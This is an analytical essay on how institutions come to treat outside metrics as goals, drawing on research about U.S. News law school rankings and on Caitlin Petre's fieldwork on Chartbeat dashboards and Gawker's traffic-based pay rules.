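# When institutions adopt a platform's metric as their own goal: newsrooms and AI labs

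## Background: how an outside measure can become an institution's goal

Institutions often start by using an outside measure as information and end by working to raise it. A university consults a ranking, a newspaper counts its readers, or a company compares its product's score on a standard test with a rival's. Some years later, people there plan their work around the number. Sociologists call the general process goal displacement, in which a means, such as a rule or a number, becomes the organization's goal. American law schools are one of the best-documented cases. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them annually in 1990, and researchers have since interviewed the people who run the schools and measured the ranking's effect on admissions.

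### The law school rankings

*Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) reports that before the ranking, law school applicants relied on acquaintances, college advisers and a few guidebooks that described the schools mostly in words. The schools also differed in their stated missions. Some concentrated on legal scholarship and some on training corporate lawyers. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) notes that others devoted themselves to social activism or to people the profession served badly. Applicants had to think about which of these missions they should value.

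*U.S. News* put all the law schools on one scale. In the years that Sauder and Lancaster studied, its formula weighted a school's reputation among academics and legal professionals at 40 percent, selectivity in admissions at 25 percent, graduates' job placement at 20 percent and faculty resources at 15 percent. The magazine then scaled the totals so that the top school scored 100. In Sauder and Lancaster's illustration, if Yale has the top total of 22 points and the University of Alabama has 10.4, Alabama's score is 100 × 10.4/22, or 47.3. The magazine ranked the top 50 schools individually and sorted the remaining 130 or so into three lower tiers.

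A score like this is a metric, a number used to judge performance. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for something harder to measure, the quality of a legal education. The proxy was narrower than its list of ingredients suggests. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 1998 analysis in which the median Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score of a school's entering class alone accounted for 90 percent of the differences in rank. The formula gave schools no credit for good teaching or for serving a poor neighborhood.

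In an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder traced the rise of the U.S. News law school ranking to its appeal to prospective students and their parents. Once those readers acted on the ranking, a low place harmed a school. Drawing on Espeland and Sauder's work, Nguyen reports that a school that held to a mission outside the formula fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. An administrator whose school had slipped from the second tier to the third described a vicious cycle in which applicants asked why they should come to a third-tier school, employers asked why they should hire from one, and the next class was weaker. *Rating the Rankings* (2009), an article on what rankings have done to higher education, points out that one school can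 rise only if another falls, which pushes schools to spend heavily on their numbers whatever the educational merit of the spending.

Law schools did spend money and staff time on improving their rankings. *Engines of Anxiety*, by Espeland and Sauder, draws on more than 200 interviews with law students, deans and other administrators. Admissions officers felt pressure to prefer applicants with high test scores over applicants with other strengths. Careers offices moved staff time from advising students to tracking who had found a job. Deans reported that schools had greatly increased their marketing and shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students whose scores would raise the median. Other tactics changed little except the figures. Sauder and Lancaster repeat a list from the acting president of the law schools' association: schools encouraged underqualified people to apply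 so that they could reject more of them, kept the first-year class small and then took strong students from other schools, and gave temporary jobs to their unemployed graduates.

Most deans did or oversaw all this without believing in the ranking. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter warning applicants against it. The deans said they had no choice, because applicants, employers and university presidents used the ranking whether or not it was valid.

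Sauder and Lancaster tested whether that fear was justified. Using admissions data from 1996 to 2003, they compared each school with itself in other years, which controlled for lasting advantages such as Yale's name or a well-known tax law program. Rank still had a significant effect on the decisions of both applicants and schools. For some schools, a change in rank altered the student body enough to affect later ranks, which is the vicious cycle the administrator described. The method cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same year, such as a new building, but it does exclude the most obvious alternative explanation, that good schools simply attract good students.

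Much of the movement that set off these reactions was close to noise. The magazine published scores only for the top 50, so Sauder and Lancaster used those to work out how the ingredients were combined and estimate the other schools' scores. The scores formed a bell curve, with most schools bunched in the middle, where the magazine drew its dividing lines. About 68 percent of the schools with a numbered rank changed place in a typical year, often because of differences too small to mean anything. In contrast, Schmalbeck had found in 2001 that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the next year's survey. But the academics and lawyers who fill in that survey already know the schools, unlike most applicants.

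The change may have gone deeper among applicants. Espeland and Sauder found that many took the ranking as a measure of their own ability, so rejection from a first-tier school felt like a personal failure. By Nguyen's account, most applicants in the online discussions Espeland and Sauder studied assumed that the aim was to get into the best school and that the ranking determined which school was best.

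One dean, a self-described outlier, did not think this a loss. The dean compared the ranking to a consumer magazine's ratings of cars and said that deans could no longer get away with grand talk about their programs. "Our job and our career goals haven't changed, but now we have metrics," the dean told the interviewers. Both a school that uses a number sensibly and one that has come to define "the best students" by it could describe themselves in those words. Much of the difficulty in studying such cases is telling the two kinds of school apart.

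### Goal displacement and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell

The idea is much older than the ranking. The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits it to Robert Michels, who in the early twentieth century studied the German Social Democratic Party, a mass party that preached democracy while salaried officials increasingly ran it. In this version, an organization replaces its founding goals with others, which frequently serve the interests of its own employees. One therefore looks for the cause of the change by asking who gains from it.

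In 1940, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that discipline and habit, rather than the self-interest Michels described, can lead officials to treat rules as goals. *Merton's Dysfunctions of Bureaucracies* (Gould and Howson, 2021) summarizes his argument that a bureaucracy trains its officials to follow rules because rules make its work predictable. The training succeeds too well, so officials come to value the rules for their own sake and keep applying them to clients whom the rules do not help.

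Neither man's argument depended on numbers, but two later maxims do, and writers on metrics often conflate them with goal displacement. Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A reader quotes its popular form beneath an article by the historian Jerry Z. Muller: "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, goes further. The more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

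The law schools show how Goodhart's law, Campbell's addition to it, and goal displacement differ. When schools hired their own graduates for a few months, applicants learned less from the employment rate. That is Goodhart's law, and it would hold even if no dean's idea of a good legal education had changed. Campbell's addition is that the work itself can suffer, as legal education did when careers offices counted students instead of advising them. Goal displacement is a change in what the school is trying to do, and it can happen even when the reported number is accurate. For example, a school might give up its work for a poor neighborhood and recruit a class with a higher median LSAT.

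Muller makes a similar distinction in his work on metric fixation, his term for the belief that numbers can replace professional judgment and that tying rewards to those numbers is the best way to motivate people. Police officers who record serious crimes as minor ones are gaming a metric, whereas teachers who drop material that isn't on the test are displacing a goal. The two problems need different remedies, because an auditor can catch the officers but would find nothing wrong with the test scores.

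### Value capture

Nguyen's paper concerns what happens in the reasoning of a person or group that takes over a metric. Value capture, the term he gives it, requires three things:

1. The agent, which may be a person or a group, has values that are rich, subtle or still unformed.
2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit statement of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
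3. That statement, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning and decisions in the relevant area.

The words "unmodified" and "dominate" narrow Nguyen's definition. Almost everybody first gets values from outside, from parents, teachers or a profession, and then adjusts them. Nguyen doesn't object to this. His definition also excludes people who merely take a metric into account. Someone who wants to work for immigration reform may reasonably look for a well-ranked law school, because rank brings influence, and still turn down the highest-ranked offer for a school that teaches the work better.

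Controlled use of a metric also falls outside the definition. Nguyen's example is a person who wants to be healthy, in some sense that is hard to put into words, and uses a step counter to aim for a daily number of steps because that target is easy to follow. After a few months the person asks whether the steps have helped, and keeps the target, changes it or throws the device away. The person follows the metric day to day but uses the fuller goal to decide whether to keep it. Nguyen adds that many captures begin this way, and that people have told him they put on the device for their health and found years later that they had forgotten the larger aim.

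Capture comes in two forms. In wholesale capture, the agent's account of its own values changes. For example, someone who entered a career for joy now cares about the money and says so. In application capture, the agent gives the same account of its values but uses the metric to apply them. Nguyen describes an academic who would say at any point in a long career that the aim was truth and understanding, but who judges each article by its citations and the journal's standing, then writes more articles like the ones that scored well. Asking this academic about values would not reveal the problem. Application capture is surely the more likely form for institutions, whose missions are written in founding documents and on office walls.

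Nguyen writes that the law schools' conduct could be understood as a case of perverse incentives rather than value capture, since administrators had to serve the ranking even if their own values had not changed. His clear example of value capture is the applicants, most of whom seemed to care about rank directly. Yet a few pages later, his list of captured agents includes universities that chase *U.S. News* rankings at the expense of a richer idea of education, and newspapers that chase clicks over their own sense of what is newsworthy. He offers no separate evidence for the newspapers, and the universities look much like the law schools, whose conduct he had just said incentives could explain.

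It is unclear what a school values if every member of its admissions committee privately despises the ranking but the committee still sorts its files by LSAT score. Nguyen says that groups can be captured, and his third condition covers decisions as well as reasoning. On that reading, a metric can dominate a school's procedures while nobody there believes in it, so the deans' letter of protest settles less than it seems to. But then a school can be both captured and responding to an incentive, and one has to ask what the committee would do if the penalty disappeared.

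Nguyen gives an example in which there was little penalty to begin with. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and its makers included many warnings that it was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose research Nguyen draws on, governments mostly ignored the warnings and worked hard to rise in the ranking, although doing so brought no concrete reward. The example is good but imperfect, because prestige is also a reward and ministers like to announce a rise.

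Nguyen argues that an institution that adopts an outside measure loses the fit between its goals and its own circumstances. He borrows from the philosopher Elijah Millgram the idea that people learn what to value by trial. They pursue a specific goal for a while, notice whether they are engaged or bored and whether things are going well, and adjust. Groups do the same. Improvising comedians have learned to accept and build on whatever a partner proposes, a rule that serves them very well but would work badly in a philosophy seminar. Similarly, a law school that has spent decades in one city, with its own students and local bar, has had the chance to work out what a good legal education means there.

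A metric built for wide use cannot contain that knowledge, and Nguyen attributes this more to the metric's function than to poor design. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter, who contrasts two old measures of land. A hide was as much land as a family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a dry one, and only people who knew the place could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but it doesn't show whether the land can feed a family. Large organizations prefer measures like the acre. Whoever adopts those measures as values also gives up the power to adjust them. No single school, for example, can rewrite the *U.S. News* formula.

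An institution that writes its own metric solves only half of this problem. Nguyen describes a campaign by the humanities departments at his university, which together chose to press for more positions and a more diverse faculty. They left out creativity, though everyone valued it, because nobody could track it from year to year. He calls this value swamping, and it happens because a large group can adopt only goals that all its members can recognize and count.

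He does not conclude that institutions should refuse such metrics. For vaccination or carbon emissions, a crude target that everyone shares may be well worth the loss of fit. His argument mostly leaves aside a harder objection, that an institution choosing its own values may choose ones that suit its staff. Michels thought party officials had done this, and the dean who liked the ranking plainly suspected colleagues of something similar. Fit with local circumstances is a benefit only if someone in the institution pays attention to the people it is meant to serve.

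### Five steps from using a metric to serving it

These distinctions can be combined into a five-step scale, though none of these writers sets it out. It runs from an institution that still decides how to use a metric to one whose only goal is the metric.

| Step | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled use | People rely on the metric but regularly check it against the mission | When the two came apart, did the institution overrule, change or drop the metric? |
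| Gaming | People raise the metric without improving what it is meant to measure | Does an independent measure of the same thing rise as well? |
| Response to incentives | The institution changes its real work because outsiders reward or punish the number | If the reward or penalty goes, does the earlier work come back? |
| Application capture | The stated mission stays the same, but the metric decides what counts as fulfilling it | Where nothing depends on the number, do people still judge the work by it? |
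| Wholesale capture | The metric replaces the mission | Do people describe the institution's purpose in terms of the metric, even among themselves? |

The stages are ordered by how much the metric has influenced the institution's goals, and an institution can skip stages. Gaming the metric can be a sign that an institution still has its own goals. A dean who inflates the employment figures but leaves the teaching alone may be protecting the school's mission from the ranking, though dishonestly. Different offices in the same school can also be at different stages.

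Some conduct fits two steps at once. Muller classes it as gaming when surgeons improve their published results by refusing difficult patients. Their skill has not improved, so their conduct meets the test for gaming. But they have also changed whom they treat because their reputation and income were threatened, and the patients they turn away suffer for it. The independent measure is the more useful test here because it covers survival among all the patients who needed the operation, while the published figure leaves out those who never got it.

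Incentives and application capture are the hardest pair to tell apart, and the law schools are a borderline case. The interviews show at least a response to incentives, since deans could say what they disliked about the ranking and what they would rather have done. Whether application capture had also occurred would become clear only if the penalties weakened, which did not happen for three decades, until a number of schools withdrew from the ranking. The distinction also becomes less clear over time. An admissions officer who joined in 2009, unlike one who joined in 1989, might never have seen students chosen any other way. People hired to carry out a policy that their school first adopted reluctantly can come to see it as simply what admissions work is.

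### Dashboards, and the researchers who watched them

A newsroom dashboard is a screen that shows what readers are doing, often second by second. It typically shows how many people are reading each story on a news site at that moment, along with page views, unique visitors (a count of different people, or at least different devices), how long readers stay and how they got there, such as through a search engine or a social network. Some organizations also ranked the results for all to see, as Gawker Media did with its leaderboards. Editors had received circulation figures and reader surveys for generations, but those arrived late and described the whole newspaper. The dashboard gave them a number for each story, and so for each reporter, early enough to change the headline.

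Newsrooms adopted traffic as a goal because of money. Advertising had long paid for most of what American newspapers did, and editors could put a dull but important report on the front page because department stores and classified advertisers paid for the paper as a whole. As readers moved online, classified advertisers went to free or cheap websites, and much of the other advertising went to companies such as Google and Facebook, which could offer a larger and better-sorted audience. The online advertising left to publishers brought in far less per reader than print had, and advertisers often paid by the view, so a story's income now depended closely on its traffic. Publishers also came to depend on platforms, outside companies that set an institution's metric by carrying its work to the public or by scoring it. *U.S. News* was a platform for law schools because it scored them, though it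 didn't distribute their work. A search engine or social network could send readers to a newspaper, then stop sending them by changing its software.

An editor looking at such a screen could be at any of the five steps. One sees that few people are reading an investigation and rewrites the headline but not the investigation. Another splits an article over several pages to get more page views. A third cuts the reporter who covers the courts because the owner needs the traffic, and regrets it. A fourth makes the same cut and concludes from the figures that court coverage was never good journalism. The third and fourth newsrooms publish identical websites, so counting their articles won't show that their reasons differ.

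For this reason, much of the best evidence comes from ethnography, in which a researcher spends weeks or months inside an organization, sitting in on meetings, watching people work and interviewing them about what they have just done. An ethnographer can see whether an editor's judgment or the dashboard prevails when the two conflict. An ethnographer can also notice differences between what people say and what they do, such as when a reporter who claims never to look at the numbers has them open in another window. Application capture would show up in these differences.

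Newsroom ethnography is weaker at showing how common a practice is, because a researcher can observe only a few newsrooms, usually those willing to let one in. People may also behave differently when they are observed. Watching one newsroom doesn't show what its editors would have published without the dashboard, particularly when owners were cutting staff and readers were moving to their phones in the same years. In the research on law schools, Sauder and Lancaster's comparison of schools over time showed that rank changed decisions but not why, and interviews gave the reasons. Newsroom ethnographers have seldom had similar data over time to compare with their notes, and those who arrived after the dashboard had to rely on editors' memories of how they chose stories before it.

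## The view that metrics take over the mission

In the most pessimistic account of newsroom dashboards, traffic comes to matter more than journalism without anyone deciding that it should. People see a number all day and their pay depends on it, so they plan their work around it. After a while they also judge the work by it, and the mission remains mainly in how they describe themselves. The best evidence for this account comes from the sociologist Caitlin Petre, who studied both a company that sold dashboards and a publisher famous for relying on them.

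### Petre's fieldwork

The dashboard company was Chartbeat, whose clients included 80 percent of the most visited publishers in the United States. Petre (2015) reports in *The Traffic Factories* that she observed its offices from August 2013 to January 2014, sat in on internal meetings and client training, and held 22 interviews with 16 employees. Chartbeat required her to withhold clients' names and data and to let it review every quotation and anecdote from its offices before publication. Of the 29 passages she submitted, Chartbeat left 24 unchanged, removed two, and cut a line or phrase from the other three. It did not see her analysis before publication, and she judged that the cuts made no substantial difference.

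The publisher was Gawker Media, a network of blogs whose eight main titles included Gawker.com (politics and celebrity gossip), Deadspin (sports) and Jezebel (feminism and women's issues). Petre conducted 30 interviews there, with writers and editors from six of the eight titles and a few executives. Between February and July 2014 she also spent a total of five days following the online group chats of two sites, attended some staff meetings and read internal memos. Gawker put no limits on what she could publish, except for occasional remarks that interviewees wanted to keep off the record.

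Five days is short for an ethnography, and nobody openly discussed metrics in the group chats while she was watching. Her account of Gawker therefore relies mostly on what people told her and on the company's rules about pay. It gives much better evidence of how the staff experienced traffic than of how traffic affected what they published.

### Why the dial beat the better measures

Chartbeat presented itself as an answer to clickbait. The top left corner of its new dashboard showed engaged time, the average time people spent actively on a page, which the software inferred from keyboard and mouse activity. Recirculation, the share of visitors who went on to a second page, appeared beside it. Another panel sorted visitors by how often they came back and counted anyone who had visited on at least eight of the previous 16 days as loyal. Christin and Petre write in *Making Peace with Metrics*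 (2020) that the dashboard pointedly left out page views, a measure that newsrooms had inherited from online advertising. Chartbeat told clients that its measures would reward careful reporting.

Chartbeat also took care not to tell editors what to do. Its dashboard did not suggest which stories to commission or where to put them, although it was technically possible. As a warning about how to lose customers, employees liked to tell a story about a rival, Visual Revenue, whose software did make suggestions. In 2013 the digital editor of *The Sun*, a British tabloid, told a conference that the software had recommended placing the singer Katy Perry above the election of a new pope, and that editors had to overrule such advice every day. In one meeting Petre attended, a Chartbeat employee assured a client that the data only confirmed what the client already knew.

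But most users had come for the dashboard's best-known feature, a dial like a speedometer that showed concurrent visitors, the number of people on the site at that second. The needle never stopped moving, and users called it addictive. Chartbeat's own staff were drawn to it too. One employee, who sometimes wrote for the company blog, described watching three readers become four and wondering who the fourth was.

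Some clients also enjoyed the dial when it could no longer show their full traffic. Chartbeat charged by the maximum number of concurrent visitors it would display. When a site went over its limit, the needle stuck at the top and the dashboard did not show by how much. Employees called this the "broken" dial. Some clients paid for a higher limit, but others preferred to keep the one they had. One client, whose limit was 2,000 (Petre altered this figure but kept the proportions), told Chartbeat that when the count reached 1,999, her team liked to imagine that the real number was 2,450 or 5,150. Her organization had briefly considered switching to a rival service but had come back within days.

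Petre asked one Chartbeat employee whether editors had taken to the product because of engaged time. The employee wished that were so but thought the reason was fear, because journalism was a brutal business and "your eyes are glued to Chartbeat because your life depends on it." At Gawker, Petre found that many writers and editors largely ignored the measures meant to reward quality and watched the dial, which was the closest thing on the screen to unique visitors, the figure that Gawker paid for. She compared the dial to candy and the other measures to vegetables. She also noticed that Chartbeat was in the same position as the publishers it served, because it was proud of the quality measures but sold the dial.

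This finding matters because the usual remedy for a bad metric is a better one. Here, people watched the cruder number even though better ones were in the most prominent corner of the same screen. Petre's evidence comes from interviews and observation, not records of where users looked, so the size of the effect is unknown. The better measures also had limits. Petre cites Chartbeat's figures for early 2015, when people online were arguing about the color of a cocktail dress and a federal agency was ruling on net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike). The gap between the two stories was narrower when measured by attention instead of clicks, but the dress still got 2.5 times as much attention.

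### How Gawker tied pay to traffic

Gawker's founder, Nick Denton, was known early on for paying writers partly by the page view, and American Journalism Review (2014) also mentions bonuses for page views above a quota. In 2010 the company shifted its focus to unique visitors. By 2014 a screen called the Big Board hung over the reception desk on the editorial floor, showing which posts across all the sites had the most concurrent visitors. Gawker had also recently added a public online leaderboard that ranked writers by the unique visitors they had brought in over the previous 30 days, with green and red arrows marking who was rising or falling. Gawker came up with the Big Board itself, and Chartbeat later built it, so the company did more than adopt a vendor's idea of success.

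Gawker set each site a monthly target for unique visitors based on the site's recent traffic, so higher traffic led to higher targets. It expected every site, large or small, to grow at the same rate. At a hypothetical 3 percent a month, a site that exactly met every target would have 43 percent more visitors after a year. A site that beat its target by 12 percent received a bonus worth 12 percent of its monthly budget, and bonuses were capped at 20 percent of the budget. The site lead, Gawker's title for an editor in chief, divided the money among the writers.

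A second rule applied to individuals. Gawker calculated an eCPM for everyone on the editorial staff, a term it borrowed from advertising. It was the salary the company paid for every 1,000 unique visitors that a person's posts brought in:

eCPM = salary ÷ (unique visitors ÷ 1,000)

Writers had to keep this figure at $20 or below, and anyone who stayed above it for a long time risked being fired. A writer on $5,000 a month therefore needed 250,000 unique visitors a month (250 × $20). One site lead told Petre about long, beautiful, carefully considered pieces that drew only 10,000 unique visitors in their first 24 hours. By the company's arithmetic, those visitors covered $200 of the writer's salary.

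If the piece took a week, or about $1,250 in pay, the writer has fallen $1,050 behind, or 52,500 visitors. To break even for the month, the writer must now attract 80,000 visitors in each of the remaining three weeks instead of 62,500, which is 28 percent more. Readers who found the piece later would reduce the shortfall, and nobody was fired over one slow month. But the rule required a certain number of visitors for every hour of reporting, regardless of what the piece was about or what it led to. Similarly, a writer who wanted a 10 percent raise had to show a lasting rise of roughly 10 percent in personal traffic.

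### What writers did about it

Writers repeated whatever had worked before. One listed the subjects that reliably did well on her site, such as unhinged letters, cute things children had done and friendships between animals of different species. The traffic to a short post about the upcoming finale of a television series astonished a site lead. She told the writer to cover the finale first thing the morning after it aired, and said she didn't care what was in the post. The second post did far worse, and the site lead never found out why, according to an excerpt in the Columbia Journalism Review from Petre's later book.

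Such disappointments were common. Writers had theories about what drew readers, usually the headline or the subject, but almost everyone could name a post that had done far better than it should have. Traffic was therefore a poor guide to what to write, but it still led writers to publish more, which was the only dependable way to raise it. One writer compared this to buying more lottery tickets to improve the odds. The same writer saw that keeping up the number of posts left no time for longer, reported features.

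Site leads said they were glad when somebody produced a long feature or essay. The one who mentioned the 10,000 visitors would not have given such pieces up, but had trouble afterward finding something to make up the traffic. Long features could therefore survive at Gawker, but the rest of the site had to compensate for their lower traffic.

The rankings also changed whom people competed with. Staff at Kotaku, the video game site, had no detailed figures for other game sites but could see exactly how the company's sports and gossip sites, Deadspin and Gawker.com, were doing. One staffer neither knew nor cared how rival game sites were faring, and asked why Kotaku shouldn't grow as fast as those two. Kotaku's staff might have compared their scoops or reviews with another game site's, but they had little except traffic to compare with a sports site's. In *Data-Driven Editorial?*, a later summary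 for newsroom managers, Petre warns that such rankings can crowd out other ways of judging work even when nobody intends them to.

Staff told Petre that low traffic left them depressed or desperate and that high traffic was thrilling for a while. One site lead had started every month for two years under stress, hoping it would go as well as the last. A writer who had been hooked on Chartbeat in earlier jobs and was trying to cut down described working at Gawker as being "a cocaine addict on vacation in Colombia." Another discussed it with a therapist. Many found abuse from commenters and strangers on social media much harder to bear than the pressure of traffic, and some turned to their traffic for comfort.

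None of this measures how much Gawker's journalism changed. Petre did not compare what the sites published under different pay rules, and she called for systematic studies of news content. She also could not compare the Gawker she saw with an earlier one free of metrics, because Denton had tied pay to traffic since the company's early days. The interviews do show that people knew of work they would have done with more time and could name the rule that left them without it.

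### Metrics as labor discipline

Petre (2021), in *All the News That's Fit to Click*, the book that grew out of this research, argues that newsroom metrics are a form of managerial surveillance and discipline, a way of getting more out of employees. Hua (2023), in *Book Review*, explains that Petre is comparing metrics to the methods of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who urged factory managers to break a job into its smallest parts, time each one and find the quickest way to do it. Journalists mostly escaped this treatment in the twentieth century. Petre's book opens with a sign that this had changed. In internal slides leaked in 2011, the internet company AOL instructed editors to choose topics by expected traffic, expected profit, turnaround time and, last, editorial integrity.

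A dashboard is harder to recognize as supervision than a manager with a stopwatch, because it resembles a game, with instant feedback and a constantly changing score. Writers at Gawker looked at it by choice. They worked harder to beat their own figures and their colleagues', and felt that the pressure came from themselves, even though managers had set the targets, written the pay formula and hung the screen on the wall. In Hua's summary, the tools raise productivity while hiding management's part in raising it. Chartbeat's politeness toward editors fits this argument well. Its tool only showed scores, so journalists felt that the decisions were still theirs. Instructions would have met resistance, as Visual Revenue's did at *The Sun*.

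Even the immediate bosses at Gawker could do little to keep writers from focusing on traffic. Several site leads told Petre that they tried to hide their own worries about traffic from their writers. One wished the writers would ignore Chartbeat and just do a good job, but could hardly stop them from checking it once they had found the password.

A factory that speeds up its line still makes the same product, but a newsroom under similar pressure may not, because some kinds of journalism take much longer than others. A post about a strange letter might take an hour and a reported feature a week, so a rule that demands more visitors per dollar of salary pushes writers away from features and toward quick posts. Labor discipline can therefore displace a newsroom's goal without first changing anyone's opinion about journalism. I think this is the most persuasive part of the case because it doesn't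 assume that journalists are vain or weak-willed.

The book also describes ways that metrics could help writers. Those at Gawker could cite their figures when they asked a skeptical boss for a raise, instead of depending on the boss's opinion alone. In 2015 Gawker became the first digital media company whose staff formed a union, and more than 60 digital newsrooms in the United States followed. According to Hua, Petre thinks the scoreboards may have contributed to unionization, because writers who sat beneath one found it hard to forget that they were employees.

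### "Clean" and "dirty" traffic

Journalists also tried to limit the influence of traffic numbers. *"Traffic whoring" or simply optimizing?* (Petre, 2022), an essay adapted from the book, describes how they separated "clean" uses of traffic data, which they felt left their integrity intact, from "dirty" ones. Petre's interviewees at *The New York Times*, where editors kept most traffic figures from reporters, usually thought it reasonable to consult the figures when choosing a story's format or publication time, but wrong to use them to decide what the paper covered.

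In January 2012, Gawker.com's editor, A. J. Daulerio, announced that for two weeks a different writer each day would be on "traffic-whoring duty" and would publish whatever seemed likely to attract the most visitors, except photo galleries, pornography and anything racist. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, quoted Daulerio as saying that this would free the other writers to do more substantial stories, which they had neglected while scouring the internet "to hit some imaginary quota."

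Surprisingly, the posts written purely for traffic drew about 55,000 views each, slightly fewer than the 60,000 or so for Gawker's other posts, according to Online Journalism Blog's *Where chasing traffic meets "important" journalism* (2012). But they were much quicker and cheaper to make. Poynter, a journalism institute, noted that in the first week they also brought in many more new visitors, which would matter to a company that counted unique visitors. The arrangement soon became more permanent. By June, according to Nieman Lab's *What makes something go viral?* (2012), a single blogger, Neetzan Zimmerman, was attracting enough readers to pay the bills while colleagues worked on less viral stories.

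Christin and Petre call this way of justifying traffic an organizational subsidy and point out that it has a respectable history. *The New York Times* added sections on homes and gardens in the 1970s partly so that their advertising would help pay for foreign news. A newsroom that uses popular stories to fund other work still has a goal besides traffic, so Gawker's experiment counts against the idea that traffic had simply replaced the mission there. But the eCPM rule that Petre found in 2014 worked against such subsidies because it compared each writer's salary with the number of visitors that writer attracted. A colleague's popular story might save the site's bonus, but it didn't improve the eCPM of a writer who had spent the week on a feature.

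Petre also doubts that packaging can be kept separate from content, because presentation affects what readers take from a story. In July 2013 BuzzFeed, a site known for popular lists and quizzes, published a piece on Egypt's political upheaval that consisted of 404 words and animated clips from the film *Jurassic Park*. The format appalled journalists elsewhere, who thought it belittled people's suffering.

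The journalists in her essay disagreed about where packaging stopped. One *Times* reporter thought that popularity should not determine how prominently the paper displayed a story. A *Times* editor described using metrics to find stories that were doing better than expected, which might then go on the home page. Both believed they were keeping the use of metrics within acceptable limits. The distinction can still be useful even if it is blurred, since a newsroom that uses traffic to decide when to publish a story has given up less than one that uses it to choose the subject. The danger is that people can describe almost any concession as packaging, including letting metrics determine what most readers see first.

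### The objection from editorial freedom

Gawker's writers told Petre that they felt free, though one would expect them to feel constrained if metrics had taken over. Some had turned down jobs at older publications where traffic mattered far less. Others had left for such jobs and then come back, so often that a trade publication named the pattern "the Gawker boomerang." Nearly everyone gave freedom as the reason. One site lead, who had come back to Gawker after working in magazines, said that Denton let the staff write whatever they wanted. Another interviewee said that Gawker encouraged writers to have a voice, while the attitude at magazines was "be yourself, but be yourself through us."

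Petre thinks it is too simple to dismiss this as self-deception, and I agree. Site leads were free to take their sites anywhere only while the traffic held up, but Gawker's writers had escaped real constraints. They answered to fewer editors, did not have to sound neutral, and could ignore the older profession's ban on paying sources for scoops. Petre concludes that journalists disagree about which constraints are the most burdensome, and that these writers minded an editor's interference more than a target.

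However, writers can feel free even if the takeover account is true, including in its worst version. Nguyen's academic came to judge articles by their citations without being ordered to. At Gawker, the editors had stepped back, which left one less judgment that might have competed with traffic. A stronger objection is that the writers may have liked writing about unhinged letters, and the metric merely rewarded them for what they would have done anyway. That was surely true of some, though interviews cannot show how many. It was not true of the writer who said that traffic "compels me to produce more" and regretted the features that went unwritten.

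Gawker's staff were also self-selected, as Petre acknowledges. The company's reputation attracted competitive applicants, and people who hated being ranked didn't apply or didn't stay. Those who remained probably suffered less from the rankings than other journalists would have, and probably responded to them more eagerly. These effects partly offset each other, but they make her findings a poor guide to how an average reporter would behave under the same rules.

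Some evidence comes from people who did not choose such a workplace. In *The Chartbeat Needle and the Damage Done*, a former editor at the online magazine *Slate* recalls the day in the 2000s when the staff received their Chartbeat logins. The editor was enchanted by the dial and soon developed an addict's habits. When a piece drew few readers, the editor began to doubt the headline, then the artwork, and sometimes the decision to assign the piece. Analytics did not rule *Slate*, in this account, but the editor still started to choose differently and commissioned perhaps one story too many about Starbucks and the novelist David Foster Wallace. This is one person's recollection, written years later by an admirer of Petre's book, but it describes a dashboard changing what an editor commissioned without a pay formula like Gawker's. Self-selection may also matter less now than it did in 2014,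 because reporters have fewer places to work without metrics. *Opting out of analytics* (2025) calls measuring journalistic work in numbers an established practice in news organizations.

### How far along the scale Gawker went

Some people certainly gamed the metric. One of Petre's interviewees described headline and tweet tricks that brought in traffic, and added that Gawker's sites had simple rules about what they would and would not do for it. There is much stronger evidence that people changed their work in response to incentives. The company rewarded and punished them according to a number, and they posted more often and reported less, though several said they would have liked to do otherwise.

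Application capture is harder to establish, because the test is whether people still judge the work by the metric when nothing depends on it, and at Gawker something always did. A few remarks suggest that traffic had become more than a condition of employment. One site lead felt "like I'm not good at my job" when traffic was only average. An editor who had been abused online early one morning took comfort when the site passed 9,000 concurrent visitors later that day, and saved a picture of the screen as proof of being good at the job. Petre also found that staff often thought a post's quality and its audience size went together to some degree, so their sense of a good story had come partly from past traffic. In *A Moment of Convergence on Metrics?*, a chapter of the same Tow Center study, she thought it likely that years of traffic incentives had conditioned which stories writers pursued.

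The *Slate* editor's story comes slightly closer to passing the test but doesn't fully pass it. A sequel, *Bored Couples in Restaurants*, recalls that more visitors could mean more advertising revenue and that somebody at *Slate* worked out how to rank all the writers by traffic. I think these accounts together make application capture probable for some individuals, but they don't establish it for Gawker as an institution.

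Traffic did not completely replace Gawker's mission, at least among those who ran the company. In a December 2014 memo to staff, quoted by NPR (2014), Denton complained that traffic had often come from "viral stories that we would rather mock" and that Gawker's journalists had been "slaves to the Facebook algorithm." He wrote that the company had missed the story of Edward Snowden's leaks and had produced nothing particularly memorable about government surveillance. Digiday's *Nick Denton to Gawker staff* reports his promise to "return to our mission." Denton could list stories the company had missed, so he still judged it by something other than traffic. The memo is also perhaps the best single piece of evidence for the pessimistic view, because it counters the suspicion that Gawker had only ever wanted traffic. Denton had designed the incentives, profited from them and could have changed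 them at any time, and by his own account they had produced a year of journalism he didn't respect. However, he was also explaining a change of management, which gave him a reason to describe the previous year as a failure.

Some of the staff had also kept their own standard. Christin and Petre describe how a private equity firm bought Deadspin and other former Gawker sites in 2019. The new chief executive told editors to quadruple page views, and management told Deadspin to concentrate on conventional sports stories, which it expected to appeal to more people. The top editor resigned, the company fired her replacement for resisting, and within days the entire editorial staff had quit. People who cared only about their figures or their pay would not have done that. But both editors pointed out that Deadspin's stories on other subjects had drawn good traffic. The staff were defending both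 their own idea of the site and the kind of coverage their old metric had rewarded, and after so many years under that metric, it is hard to tell how far the two differed.

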